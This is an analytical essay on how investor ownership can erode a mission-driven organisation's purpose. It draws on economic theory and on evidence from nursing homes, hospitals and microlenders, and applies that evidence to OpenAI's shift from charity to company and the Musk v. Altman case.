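A lab's founders can believe in its mission and still lose control of the lab once other people own a share of the profits. Investors may want different directors, and staff paid in shares may start to worry about the share price. Economists and lawyers have several theories of how this happens, and some of the best evidence comes from nursing homes, hospitals and companies that lend to the poor, because many of them changed owners and researchers measured what followed.

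### Buyers who cannot check what they get

In 1980, the legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued that many nonprofits exist because of "contract failure", which occurs when buyers can't judge the quality of what they are paying for. Suppose a man pays a nursing home $8,000 a month to look after his mother, who has dementia and can't tell him whether anyone came when she called at night. If the home's owner cut $1,000 of night care and kept the money, the son would probably never know. A nonprofit home can also earn a surplus, but it may not distribute that money to the people who control it. Its manager therefore has less to gain from cheating, which gives the son some reason to trust it more.

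A nonprofit cannot distribute profit, but its manager may still be tempted to cut night care to pay for a higher salary. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) concludes that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy. It objects to comparing only what nonprofit and for-profit managers would gain from cheating, because what they could lose also matters. An owner whose $50 million business would collapse in a scandal may be more careful than a salaried manager who could find another job.

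*Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* argues that contract failure fits donors' situation much better than customers'. Someone who gives $100 to feed families abroad never sees the food, whereas most customers at least receive what they pay for.

Like those donors, OpenAI's first funders had little way to check whether the research they paid for helped everyone, as it was supposed to. Some of its first employees also seem to have relied on OpenAI being a nonprofit. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre on nonprofits at UCLA, told Chicago Booth's podcast that Greg Brockman reportedly offered jobs to ten researchers at much lower salaries than Google or Microsoft would pay. Nine accepted because they were concerned about how AI would develop.

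The theory of contract failure fits some AI products better than others, since code is much easier to check than personal advice. Hardly anyone outside a lab can tell how thoroughly it tested a model for dangerous abilities. Contract failure is therefore a reason to want a nonprofit in charge of the work that customers can't inspect. But a nonprofit can't sell shares, because it can't distribute profit, and labs have raised much of the money for their computing power by selling shares.

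### Amoral drift

Hart and Zingales (2017) argued in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* that a company could come to ignore the public's welfare even if most of its shareholders cared about it. This process, which they called "amoral drift", begins with a choice between a clean and a dirty way of doing business.

Suppose a company with a million shares can either operate cleanly and earn $100 a share, or pollute and earn $150 a share while costing other people $60 a share. Operating cleanly is better overall, because polluting creates only $90 a share after subtracting the damage. Friedman might tell shareholders to donate the extra $50 to a clean-up. Hart and Zingales reply that this works only if $50 can undo $60 of damage, and that often nobody can undo the damage at all.

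Let λ be the weight that a shareholder gives to each dollar of damage, from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as a dollar of profit). The shareholder will vote for clean if

100 > 150 − 60λ

which is true when λ is above five-sixths. Suppose most shareholders care that much, so clean would win a vote. A bidder who cares only about money can still take over the company:

1. The bidder offers $120 for every share, and announces that after gaining a majority it will force the remaining shareholders out at $110.
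2. Each shareholder owns so little of the company that their decision almost certainly won't affect the outcome, so they don't feel responsible for it.
3. Shareholders who expect the bid to succeed will sell, because $120 is better than $110. Those who expect it to fail will also sell, because they can buy their shares back for $100.
4. The bidder gets the company, makes it dirty and earns $30 a share.
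5. Directors who want to keep their jobs see this coming and make the company dirty first, which leaves a bidder nothing to gain.

The shareholders gain $20 a share and the bidder $30, while outsiders lose $60. The process doesn't work in reverse, because a bidder who wanted to clean up a dirty company would have to pay $150 for shares that would then earn only $100.

Hart and Zingales acknowledge that American law has made such bids much harder. Court decisions in Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, largely prevent bidders from forcing shareholders out at a much lower price. Boards can also use "poison pills", which make a hostile takeover so expensive that a bidder effectively has to win a shareholder vote first. Hart and Zingales think some drift remains because many directors wrongly believe they have a legal duty to maximise share value.

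A hostile bid for a frontier lab is even less likely, because Alphabet's founders hold shares with extra votes and a trust elects directors at Anthropic. Amoral drift at a lab would therefore come mainly from what its directors believe they owe shareholders, or from the lab's need to raise more money.

Shareholders do not always push for profit. *The New Corporate Governance* (Hart and Zingales, 2022) describes a dramatic increase in shareholder campaigns on environmental and social issues, including some for changes that may lower a company's market value. This supports the paper's view that people can be more public-spirited when they vote than when they sell, so giving shareholders more say would not always make a company less responsible.

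Competition can reduce the profit that shareholders give up by acting in the public interest. Suppose a factory can make 10 million units at a cost of $6 each if it is dirty, or $8 if it is clean. When the price is $10, choosing clean costs the shareholders $20 million in profit. If competitors drive the price down to $7, a clean factory would have to close, but the shareholders would give up only $10 million. They need less public spirit to choose clean at the lower price, though workers and managers who want to keep their jobs might oppose that choice.

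If there are only two companies, a clean one may lose its customers to a dirty one that does even more damage. Hart and Zingales ask whether it is acceptable to do something bad if others would do it anyway, but they leave the question open. Anthropic made a similar argument about competitors when it dropped its commitment to pause.

On the Chicago Booth podcast in 2025, Zingales criticised investors who wanted OpenAI's nonprofit to give up control. He argued that the nonprofit would get in their way only when the most profitable decision was bad for humanity, and that investors should not be in charge then. His co-host, Bethany McLean, suggested that a lab that falls behind loses its influence over how AI develops. Hart and Zingales noted in 2017 that investors can also want control for an innocent reason, because a board that nobody can remove may protect incompetent managers.

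### Staff and suppliers who own shares

OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies when they adopted their unusual structures, so they didn't have many small shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (Harvard Law Review, 2025) argues that they protected themselves against the wrong people. They limited the power of ordinary investors but gave large stakes to what the article calls "superstakeholders", the employees and technology companies they couldn't do without.

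Employees who receive only a salary usually prefer a stable company, because a risky decision could lose them their jobs and won't make them rich. Employees who also own shares have more to gain from risk. If a researcher owns $5 million of stock and a delayed release would lower the price by 10%, the delay costs her $500,000. She also has little to fear if the company fails, because other labs would hire her. Start-ups pay in shares because they are short of cash, and the value of those shares can grow quickly. In a sale of employees' shares in February 2024, OpenAI was worth $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

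Suppliers of computing power have a different kind of leverage. Microsoft is thought to have provided much of its investment in OpenAI as cloud-computing credits, and Altman once said that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within days. The Harvard Law Review article offers only speculation about why. Employees may have wanted to protect their shares, but they may also have trusted Altman more than the directors who fired him.

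A supplier may want a lab to grow faster than other shareholders do. Suppose a cloud company owns 5% of a lab and makes $3 billion in profit from selling it computing. If the contract lowers the lab's value by $2 billion, the cloud company loses $100 million on its shares but still comes out $2.9 billion ahead. Suppliers do invest in labs. For example, seven chip and cloud companies bought $26 billion of Anthropic's stock alongside its IPO.

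Employees can also use their leverage to make a lab more careful, as researchers do when they resign over safety. Whether an employee's shares outweigh safety concerns probably varies by person. Someone who has already sold enough stock to retire can afford to object, while someone who can't sell yet may wait.

The article describes two ways to reduce the influence of profit. A lab could give employees more shares if it met safety goals. But somebody would have to measure safety, and the awards usually depend on about three years of results, while some dangers might take much longer to appear. The lab could also raise cash by selling bonds that turn into shares if the founders abandon the mission, and use the cash to pay staff and suppliers. Existing shareholders would then have a reason to defend the mission, because they would lose part of their stake if it changed. Finding enough buyers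 for these bonds would be difficult.

| Theory | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract failure | When a nonprofit becomes for-profit, quality falls most where buyers can't check it | Hidden quality holds up after the change |
| Amoral drift | Companies with many small shareholders drop costly commitments, even if most shareholders would vote to keep them | Such companies keep costly commitments for years without special protection from takeovers |
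| Superstakeholders | A lab moves towards profit even if its ordinary shareholders are weak | Staff with large unsold stakes push for costly delays, or labs whose staff own little change just as quickly |

### Nursing homes under private equity

A private equity firm buys companies, often with borrowed money, and tries to make them more profitable before selling them. These firms owned less than 1% of US skilled nursing facilities in 2005 and 9% in 2015, according to NBER's *How Patients Fare When Private Equity Funds Acquire Nursing Homes* (2021).

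*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) studied about 12,400 for-profit nursing homes between 2000 and 2017. Private equity firms bought 1,674 of them in 128 deals. The sample included 4.2 million short-stay patients, usually recovering after hospital treatment, who were on Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. The main outcome was whether a patient died during the stay or in the following 90 days.

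Gupta and colleagues compared nursing homes before and after private equity firms bought them. After allowing for trends elsewhere, they found that the death rate rose by 0.3 percentage points, or about 2%. But the new owners also took in healthier patients, which could hide a larger effect. To deal with this, the researchers used differences in how far patients lived from private equity homes. People tend to choose a home near where they live, so two similar patients may end up in different homes only because one lives closer to a home that private equity owns. The researchers estimated that going to a private equity home raised the death rate by 11%, or between one and two extra deaths for every 100 patients. An earlier version of the study, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, estimated 10%, or 20,150 lives lost over twelve years.

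Other changes help to explain the deaths. Nursing assistants, who provide most everyday care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient per day. Patients lost mobility and reported more pain. The homes hired more registered nurses, who handle medical treatment, and seem to have maintained the quality of care for their sickest patients. The extra deaths were mostly among lower-risk patients, who depended more on the assistants. Some patients did slightly better.

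The homes paid more in fees to their new owners and in rent on buildings that had been sold, and their interest payments more than tripled. The homes themselves did not report higher profits. The estimate based on distance suggests they billed Medicare 8% more per stay.

Gupta and colleagues' study of nursing homes bought by private equity firms is the strongest evidence in this area that a more intense pursuit of profit can harm people who can't judge what they are getting. They saw no sign of a decline before the purchases, though they could not completely rule out that the firms chose homes that were about to get worse. However, all the homes were already for-profit, so the study shows what happened when one kind of investor replaced another, not what happens when a nonprofit takes investors for the first time.

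### Hospitals that became for-profit

Hospitals that became for-profit provide a test of how investors' claims change an organisation with a public purpose, though the results conflict. *Are for-profit hospital conversions harmful to patients and to Medicare?* (Picone, Chou and Sloan, 2002) examined 73,503 admissions of older patients to 3,645 US hospitals between 1984 and 1995. 133 of these hospitals changed from nonprofit or government ownership to for-profit ownership.

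Patients admitted one to two years after a hospital became for-profit were about 9 percentage points more likely to die within a year than those admitted at least five years before the change. This was a large increase on the earlier death rate of about 25%. By the third year, the increase had disappeared in the main analysis, although another version still showed a rise of 5 points. Hospitals that moved away from for-profit ownership showed no similar rise, so the disruption of changing owners probably doesn't fully explain it.

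The 9-point figure is very uncertain because it depends on only about 200 admissions in those two years, with a margin of error from roughly 2 to 17 points. But the timing fits the hospitals' cuts to staff and wages, which were sharpest around the time of the change and later partly reversed. Picone and colleagues suggest that the new managers were told to raise profits, saw that patients were doing worse, and eased off.

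A much larger study found no such harm. Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha compared 237 hospitals that became for-profit, which treated more than 1.8 million of the study's patients (Healio, 2014), with 631 similar hospitals that did not. Profit margins rose by 1.8 percentage points more at the converting hospitals, but death rates did not change significantly. Both groups got better at following recommended treatment, by 6% at the converting hospitals and 5.6% at the others. The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?* reports that the study found no change in the share of poor or minority patients, and notes that most earlier data came from the 1990s. In Harvard Gazette's *Hospitals converting to for-profit status show better financial health* (2014), Jha called the focus on ownership "a distraction" from improving care.

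Joynt and colleagues studied so many patients that they would probably have detected an increase as large as 9 points. Hospitals may have learned from earlier mistakes, or the older estimate may have been too high. Either way, their result is evidence against the prediction that hidden quality always falls when investors arrive.

Deaths are only one measure of a hospital's benefit to the public. *Corporate Behavior When Running the Firm for Stakeholders* (Herpfer, Lin and Maturana, 2024) followed 5,064 hospitals from 1991 to 2019, of which 509 became for-profit. Hospitals often convert because they are in financial trouble, so in a simple comparison, problems the new owners inherited could look like effects of the conversion. The researchers therefore used changes in state laws that made conversion harder or easier. These laws affected which hospitals converted but seem to have had little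 to do with how well the hospitals were doing.

Hospitals that converted from nonprofit to for-profit spent less on emergency rooms, treated fewer patients on Medicaid (the public insurance programme for people with low incomes) and provided less social work. They did more of the profitable kinds of surgery. Patients became less satisfied, and nearby nonprofit hospitals had to treat more emergency patients. The converted hospitals also replaced doctors on their boards with people who had business degrees.

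These findings conflict with Joynt and colleagues' result on poor patients, perhaps because the studies covered different years and used different methods. Herpfer and colleagues deal better with the problem of troubled hospitals, provided the state laws affected patients only through conversions.

The study also found that the converted hospitals did not become more profitable overall, because they had to pay more tax and lost public support. The services they cut were ones that nonprofit hospitals must provide to keep their tax exemption. The nonprofits may have served poor patients partly because they benefited financially, in which case the tax rules protected the mission at least as much as the lack of shareholders did.

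Comparing different hospitals at one point in time is less informative, because the hospitals serve different places and patients. In *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals*, 71% of nurses at for-profit hospitals said that staffing was unsafe, against 54% at nonprofits. Yet in *Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction*, a slightly smaller share of heart-attack patients died during their first stay at for-profit hospitals (6.26%) than at nonprofits (6.53%).

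### Lenders to the poor

Microlenders make small loans to people whom ordinary banks turn away. Many began as charities and later took money from investors so that they could lend to more people, much as AI labs did to pay for computing power. Compartamos, a Mexican microlender that started as a nonprofit, listed its shares in 2007. Muhammad Yunus, who had won the Nobel Peace Prize for his work on microcredit, accused the company of profiting from the poor.

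Compartamos's very high interest rates don't by themselves show that its loans did harm. Angelucci, Karlan and Zinman (2015) ran a randomised trial in which Compartamos, charging about 110% a year, expanded into some areas and not others. They surveyed more than 16,000 households and found no transformative effect, good or bad, after a little over two years on average. The trial measured the effect of offering loans, so it can't show whether a nonprofit would have charged less.

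SKS Microfinance, an Indian lender that began as a nonprofit, sold shares to the public in August 2010. Within months, the state of Andhra Pradesh restricted microlenders after reports that borrowers under pressure to repay had killed themselves. Many borrowers then stopped repaying, and SKS's shares lost most of their value. Pursuing rapid growth for investors may have encouraged reckless lending, but other lenders in the state were also growing fast, so the case doesn't show how much the share sale contributed.

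Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch (2009) compared hundreds of microlenders and found that commercial banks made larger loans than nonprofits and that women made up a smaller share of the banks' borrowers. This may be because investors draw lenders away from the poorest customers, or because banks and nonprofits chose different customers from the start.

### How much of this applies to AI labs

The average US nursing home gets 75% of its revenue from the government. Medicare pays more for sicker patients, but an owner who provides worse care can often collect the same amount. Gupta and colleagues found that the decline in quality came from homes that relied more heavily on Medicare. AI labs mostly sell to customers who pay with their own money and can stop paying. People who use a free chatbot funded by advertising are more like nursing-home patients, because someone else provides the revenue.

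Patients are also unusually captive. They tend to choose the closest home and may be too ill or confused to leave. Chatbot users can leave much more easily, although those who feel attached to a particular chatbot may not want to.

Competition between labs is another reason to be optimistic that customers will benefit. Gupta and colleagues cite research by Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta, who found that private equity owners made nurses more available in nursing homes that faced more competition and less available in those that faced less. If AI works the same way, investors will push labs to improve what customers notice as long as there are several good labs to choose from.

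The findings about emergency rooms are less reassuring, because they concern services that bring in little money. A lab's closest equivalent is safety work that protects outsiders, which customers have little reason to pay for. If a lab cut that work, other organisations might have to deal with the consequences, as nearby hospitals did when they took in more emergency patients. Nonprofit hospitals risk losing their tax exemption if they neglect the public, but a lab that is a public benefit corporation has no such exemption.

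The hospital studies also compare organisations that could exist under either kind of ownership. A frontier lab may not have that choice, because donations would not cover its costs. Even if investors make a lab less careful, the public could still be better off with that lab than without it, depending on what its products are worth and who would have taken its place.

The hospitals studied by Picone and colleagues seem to have restored some staff after more patients died. A lab could also learn from frequent, visible failures, such as a model that gives bad medical advice, but it can't rely on learning this way from a catastrophe that happens once.

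## OpenAI's change from charity to company

OpenAI went through the same kind of conversion as the hospitals and microlenders, but in several stages and with far more money. It began as a charity that nobody could own. It was worth $852 billion by June 2026, when it filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, according to Fortune (2026). At each stage, its leaders argued that the mission needed more money than OpenAI could raise under its existing structure.

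### The charity of 2015

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about artificial intelligence. He thought nobody could stop humanity from developing it, and that someone other than Google should develop it first. Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI lab. Altman proposed a nonprofit that would hold the technology for the world, while the people who built it received "startup-like compensation". So even the first plan allowed staff, though not investors, to become rich.

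When OpenAI launched that December, it said that its aim was "to build value for everyone rather than shareholders" (OpenAI, 2015). It said it would share any patents with the world and encourage its researchers to publish their work. Altman, Musk and other backers committed $1 billion, but OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it over the next few years.

The founders made a stricter promise in the certificate of incorporation, the legal document that created the nonprofit. Under its main terms, quoted in Latsonas's *The Punctilio of Humanity* (2026), OpenAI was "not organized for the private gain of any person", and its property was "irrevocably dedicated" to advancing safe AI research. If OpenAI broke these terms, the attorney general of Delaware or California, the state's chief legal officer, could sue it on the public's behalf.

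The public therefore got a promise that officials could enforce, while donors could only hope that the research would do some good. Raising money this way proved hard. OpenAI received $130.5 million in donations as a nonprofit, about 13% of the sum its backers had announced. Musk gave $38 million of that, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

### The talks of 2017

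By 2017, the founders believed they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk wanted to control the for-profit arm, and later suggested merging OpenAI into his car company, Tesla. The others refused, and he left the board in February 2018. By then, nobody in the talks was arguing that OpenAI should be purely a charity, and much of the dispute was about who would control the company.

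OpenAI still sounded like a charity in public. Altman told an interviewer in 2017 that "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders".

Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, kept private notes during the talks, and Musk's lawyers later used them as evidence. Brockman wrote that he did not want to say they were committed to the nonprofit, because that would be a lie if they became a company three months later. He also asked what would take his own wealth to $1 billion. OpenAI replied that Musk's side quoted the notes out of context.

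Brockman's notes show that he was thinking about his own wealth when he and his colleagues were deciding what to do with a charity. They don't prove that he wanted a company mainly to get rich, since people write down all kinds of thoughts during a negotiation, and OpenAI did not create its for-profit arm until more than a year later.

### The capped-profit company of 2019

In March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing power and staff. Altman later said that OpenAI had tried and failed to raise the money as a nonprofit. A colleague had told him that too little would happen if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit and too much if it became an ordinary company, so they looked for something in between.

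OpenAI created a company, OpenAI LP, controlled by the nonprofit's board. Investors and staff could receive a share of its returns up to a limit, and the nonprofit would own everything above that. OpenAI called this arrangement "capped profit". For the first investors, the cap was 100 times their investment. TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, which would reach the cap only after returning $1 billion.

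An investor who puts in I dollars, with a cap of k times the investment, receives the stake's earnings, R, up to k × I. The nonprofit receives the rest. According to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor, and Altman said in 2021 that they were down to "single digits". The table shows who would get the earnings of a $10 million stake with caps of 100 and 5 times the investment.

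| Stake earns | Investor, cap of 100 | Nonprofit, cap of 100 | Investor, cap of 5 | Nonprofit, cap of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | $40 million | $0 | $40 million | $0 |
| $500 million | $500 million | $0 | $50 million | $450 million |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion | $50 million | $4.95 billion |

With investors' returns capped at 100 times their investment, the nonprofit would get nothing unless OpenAI became one of the most successful investments in history. OpenAI thought this was a real possibility, and expected that if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed to investors and staff.

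A cap can also make investors more cautious. Suppose a $10 million stake will certainly return $1 billion if OpenAI is careful, while a reckless plan has an even chance of returning $10 billion or nothing. Without a cap, the reckless plan returns $5 billion on average, and an investor may well prefer it. A cap of 100 times the stake limits the return to $1 billion, so the reckless plan returns only $500 million on average and the investor will prefer the careful one.

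The nonprofit, by contrast, would get an average of $4.5 billion from the reckless plan and nothing from the careful one. The cap therefore moved the financial temptation to be reckless from the investors to the nonprofit, so it mattered a great deal that the nonprofit's directors had a duty to its mission rather than its finances.

OpenAI added several rules to protect that duty. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and those who did could not vote when the mission and the investors' interests might conflict. Investors and staff signed agreements that the company's obligation to its charter came first, even if they lost everything they had put in. The agreements put this warning in a big purple box at the start. The public gave up its exclusive claim to whatever OpenAI earned in return for a much better-funded lab that a charity still controlled.

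OpenAI said it would focus on research instead of commercial products, and that it hoped to wait until it had built safe AGI to work out how to pay investors. Four months later, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion and became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling its technology. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that the deal did not contradict the founding philosophy. He said that selling licences would pay for the work on AGI, and that OpenAI would refuse any licence that went against the mission. He may have been sincere, but OpenAI had planned to put off commercial work, and its need for money had already changed that plan.

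The structure did raise money. Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, about 100 times what OpenAI had received in donations. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. But in 2023, OpenAI reportedly changed its rules so that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would rise to about 619 times after ten years, and the investor with $10 million in the company could receive up to about $6.2 billion.

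### The dismissal and return of Altman

Altman told the US Congress in May 2023 that OpenAI's structure ensured it "remains focused on [its] long-term mission". He said the nonprofit controlled the company, its directors had to serve the mission, and most of them were independent. He also said that "binding legal commitments" capped profits and that AGI would belong to the nonprofit.

Six months later, on 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors used the board's power to dismiss Altman and announced that they no longer had confidence in his leadership. One of them, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had gathered complaints about Altman's honesty with help from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Almost all of the roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman returned on 22 November, and three of the four directors who had dismissed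 him left the board.

A law firm that OpenAI hired to investigate concluded that trust between Altman and the board had broken down, and that his dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the company's finances. Some accounts, however, say the directors worried about how fast Altman was selling products. AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* reports that Murati, in later testimony, accused Altman of "creating chaos" and deceiving senior staff, but that she also feared OpenAI would fall apart and wanted him to stay.

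The dismissal was the first serious test of the nonprofit's control. The directors did not need investors' permission to remove the chief executive. But they could not make the staff stay, and a charity that controlled a company with no employees would have had little influence over AGI. A board that knows this will hesitate to dismiss a popular chief executive again, even for a good reason.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

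OpenAI raised another $6.6 billion in late 2024. The money would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company whose investors could earn unlimited profits (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). OpenAI then proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The nonprofit would receive shares and fund work in areas such as health care, education and science.

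OpenAI gave two main reasons for the change. Its competitors could offer ordinary shares, which investors and recruits understood and preferred, and its existing structure did not allow its board to "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission".

Opponents of the change sent a letter, *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues, 2025), to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in April 2025. The signatories included ten former OpenAI employees and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who came up with the theory of amoral drift, also signed.

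The signatories accepted that a commercial company might be able to build AGI responsibly, but they objected that OpenAI had promised something more and had benefited from the promise. They compared the plan to a hypothetical charity for the safe development of nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to spend the money on other good causes. The charity could never buy back that much influence over the bomb, however much money it raised.

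They also disputed that the plan would make the nonprofit rich. The nonprofit already owned all the profits above the caps, so it would mostly be exchanging one valuable asset for another. OpenAI had put no price on control. Musk's $97.4 billion offer for OpenAI in February 2025 suggested that control was worth a great deal to at least one buyer, though he owned a competing lab and may have wanted to obstruct OpenAI.

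OpenAI's argument about competition was the hardest for the signatories to answer, since a lab that falls behind may lose its influence. They replied that losing influence matters only if humanity is better off with OpenAI in the lead than with one of its rivals. The biggest difference between OpenAI and its rivals was its legal duty to humanity, which OpenAI was proposing to drop. They added that if the aim was for an American lab to beat a Chinese one, OpenAI could help another American lab.

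They also noted that investors' complaints about the unfamiliar profit caps were a reason to change the caps, but that OpenAI had not explained why it also needed to remove the nonprofit's control.

In May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Altman told employees that OpenAI would still replace its "complex capped-profit" arrangement with "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". The new plan therefore preserved nonprofit control, the safeguard opponents cared about most, but removed the caps on investors' profits.

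### The restructuring of October 2025

OpenAI completed the change in October 2025, after long negotiations with the two attorneys general, who had raised the possibility of blocking it. The business became a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

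The Foundation owns 26% of the company's shares but can still appoint and remove its directors, so it has more power than a 26% shareholder normally would. Gioino writes that the Foundation "ceded 74% control", but that figure measures share ownership. The Foundation did give up its right to all returns above the caps.

Whether that was a good trade depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. Suppose the old caps would have let investors and staff take a total of $740 billion before the nonprofit received anything. This figure is invented because OpenAI has not published the real total.

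| Total that OpenAI pays out | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's share with 26% of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $260 billion | $260 billion |
| $3 trillion | $2.26 trillion | $780 billion |

The nonprofit does better with shares than with the old profit caps if OpenAI is just a very successful company, but much worse if OpenAI comes to dominate the economy. OpenAI had designed the caps for the second possibility. Altman once said that AGI might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", meaning everything anyone could ever reach, and that one group of investors should certainly not have it. The restructuring removed the caps that would have stopped investors from keeping most of that value.

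Three considerations make the trade look better for the public. The rising caps would have reduced the nonprofit's claim anyway. Shares also have value today, whereas profits above the caps might never have arrived. The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, although OpenAI did not say how many.

The most obvious benefit went to investors, whose returns were no longer capped. The new structure also makes it easier for OpenAI to sell more shares. Altman has called a public offering the "most likely path" for the company because it needs so much capital. Each sale can shrink the Foundation's percentage stake, which has already fallen to about 22.5%. That stake is still worth about $192 billion at the $852 billion valuation.

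### The reworded mission

OpenAI's nonprofit also rewrote its mission statement over these years. Its tax filing for 2024, which OpenAI released a month after the restructuring, cut parts of the statement, and critics have cited those cuts as evidence that OpenAI now puts profit first.

Gioino reports that OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its mission, but in the filings she quotes, that word appears only in 2022 and 2023. The earlier ones referred to building "safe" AI. The sentence OpenAI kept, about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, was already in its 2018 charter and the nonprofit's amended articles of 2020. OpenAI therefore brought the tax form into line with wording it had used for years and left out the rest, rather than inventing a weaker mission to please its new shareholders.

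Some of the older changes in OpenAI's filings show more about how its plans developed. In the filings for 2016 and 2017, OpenAI promised to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". It dropped that promise from the 2018 filing, before it had any investors. In 2021 it stopped describing its aim as helping the world to build safe AI, and said that it would develop and deploy the technology itself. It still described itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" in its filing for 2023, by which time Microsoft had put in $13 billion.

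The wording of the founding announcement has also changed slightly. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the text on the day it came out, including OpenAI's hope that AI would be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words a day later. The version now on OpenAI's website ends the phrase with "as possible", leaving out "safely". This is weak evidence of anything, since someone may have been fixing an awkward sentence.

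OpenAI says that it changed the words to serve the same goal, and that it still plans to pursue the mission mainly by building safe AGI. Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts professor who first drew attention to the cuts, objects that people will find it harder to hold the board to account for neglecting safety if the mission does not mention it. That is a reason to restore the word, whatever OpenAI's motive for removing it.

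### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued OpenAI in February 2024, withdrew the case and filed a new one in federal court that August. He dropped his fraud claims shortly before the trial began in Oakland, California, in April 2026. In his two main remaining claims, he accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of breach of charitable trust, meaning misuse of assets that donors gave for a charitable purpose, and unjust enrichment, meaning unfair profit from that misuse. He also accused Microsoft of helping them.

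Musk said Altman had stolen a charity. His lawyers argued that OpenAI moved its staff and intellectual property into the for-profit company after 2019 and treated the nonprofit as a "shell". They also pointed to Brockman's stake in OpenAI, worth nearly $30 billion, or about 230 times what the nonprofit had raised from donors. Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, undo the for-profit structure, and make OpenAI and Microsoft pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion.

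OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had given his $38 million without conditions, so there was no charitable trust for him to enforce. They said he had supported a for-profit arm himself and objected only after he had failed to get control of it and had started his own AI company, xAI. They also argued that OpenAI had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, and that restructuring had created an exceptionally well-funded charity.

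After a three-week trial, the jury deliberated for less than two hours. On 18 May 2026, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring his claims, and they concluded that he had noticed the conduct he was complaining about more than three years before he sued. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the case.

The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. A court can dismiss a claim that was filed too late without deciding whether it is true. The Decoder (2026) reports that, according to the verdict form, the jurors answered only the questions about timing. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that they also did not decide the claim against Microsoft, or OpenAI's argument that Musk had himself acted unfairly by trying to hire away its staff.

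Musk called the verdict a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He had not yet filed the appeal when Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reported this in May. He may find it difficult to win because the jury's conclusion about when he learned of OpenAI's conduct is a finding of fact, which appeals courts rarely overturn. The judge said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot, according to Fortune (2026). Even if Musk won the appeal, the court would probably only allow him to continue the case.

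The attorneys general came closer to judging the matter, because enforcing a charity's purpose is their job. California's attorney general declined to join Musk's lawsuit, and both attorneys general accepted the 2025 restructuring after winning concessions. Their acceptance is some evidence that the final arrangement was lawful, but officials can settle for many reasons, including the cost of a long legal fight with a rich company. They did not rule on whether OpenAI had kept its original promise.

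### Two readings of the same history

OpenAI's defenders say it needed investors' money because the donations it received would not pay for the computing power behind a modern frontier model. Investors gave billions, and the results include ChatGPT, which more than a billion people now use each week, and a foundation that holds shares worth over 1,000 times what donors gave. In their view, investors and the public both gained, while a pure charity would have kept its promise to have no shareholders but would have had very little to offer anyone.

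This argument is stronger for the change in 2019 than for the one in 2025. OpenAI built ChatGPT while it still had caps on investors' profits and a nonprofit in full control, and it raised Microsoft's $13 billion under those terms. Its success shows that investors with capped profits can fund a great deal. Defenders can reply that OpenAI's needs have since grown from billions of dollars to hundreds of billions, and that investors in 2024 made removing the caps a condition of their money. But that condition doesn't show what terms they would have accepted if OpenAI had refused.

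Critics argue that OpenAI put private enrichment ahead of a binding promise. They rely mostly on its leaders' own statements, from the 2015 description of its property as "irrevocably dedicated" to the safeguards Altman described to Congress in 2023. They can also point out that OpenAI gave up the profit caps just when the caps could realistically have cost investors money. Brockman's notes show that at least one founder had thought about becoming very rich, and his stake shows that he later did.

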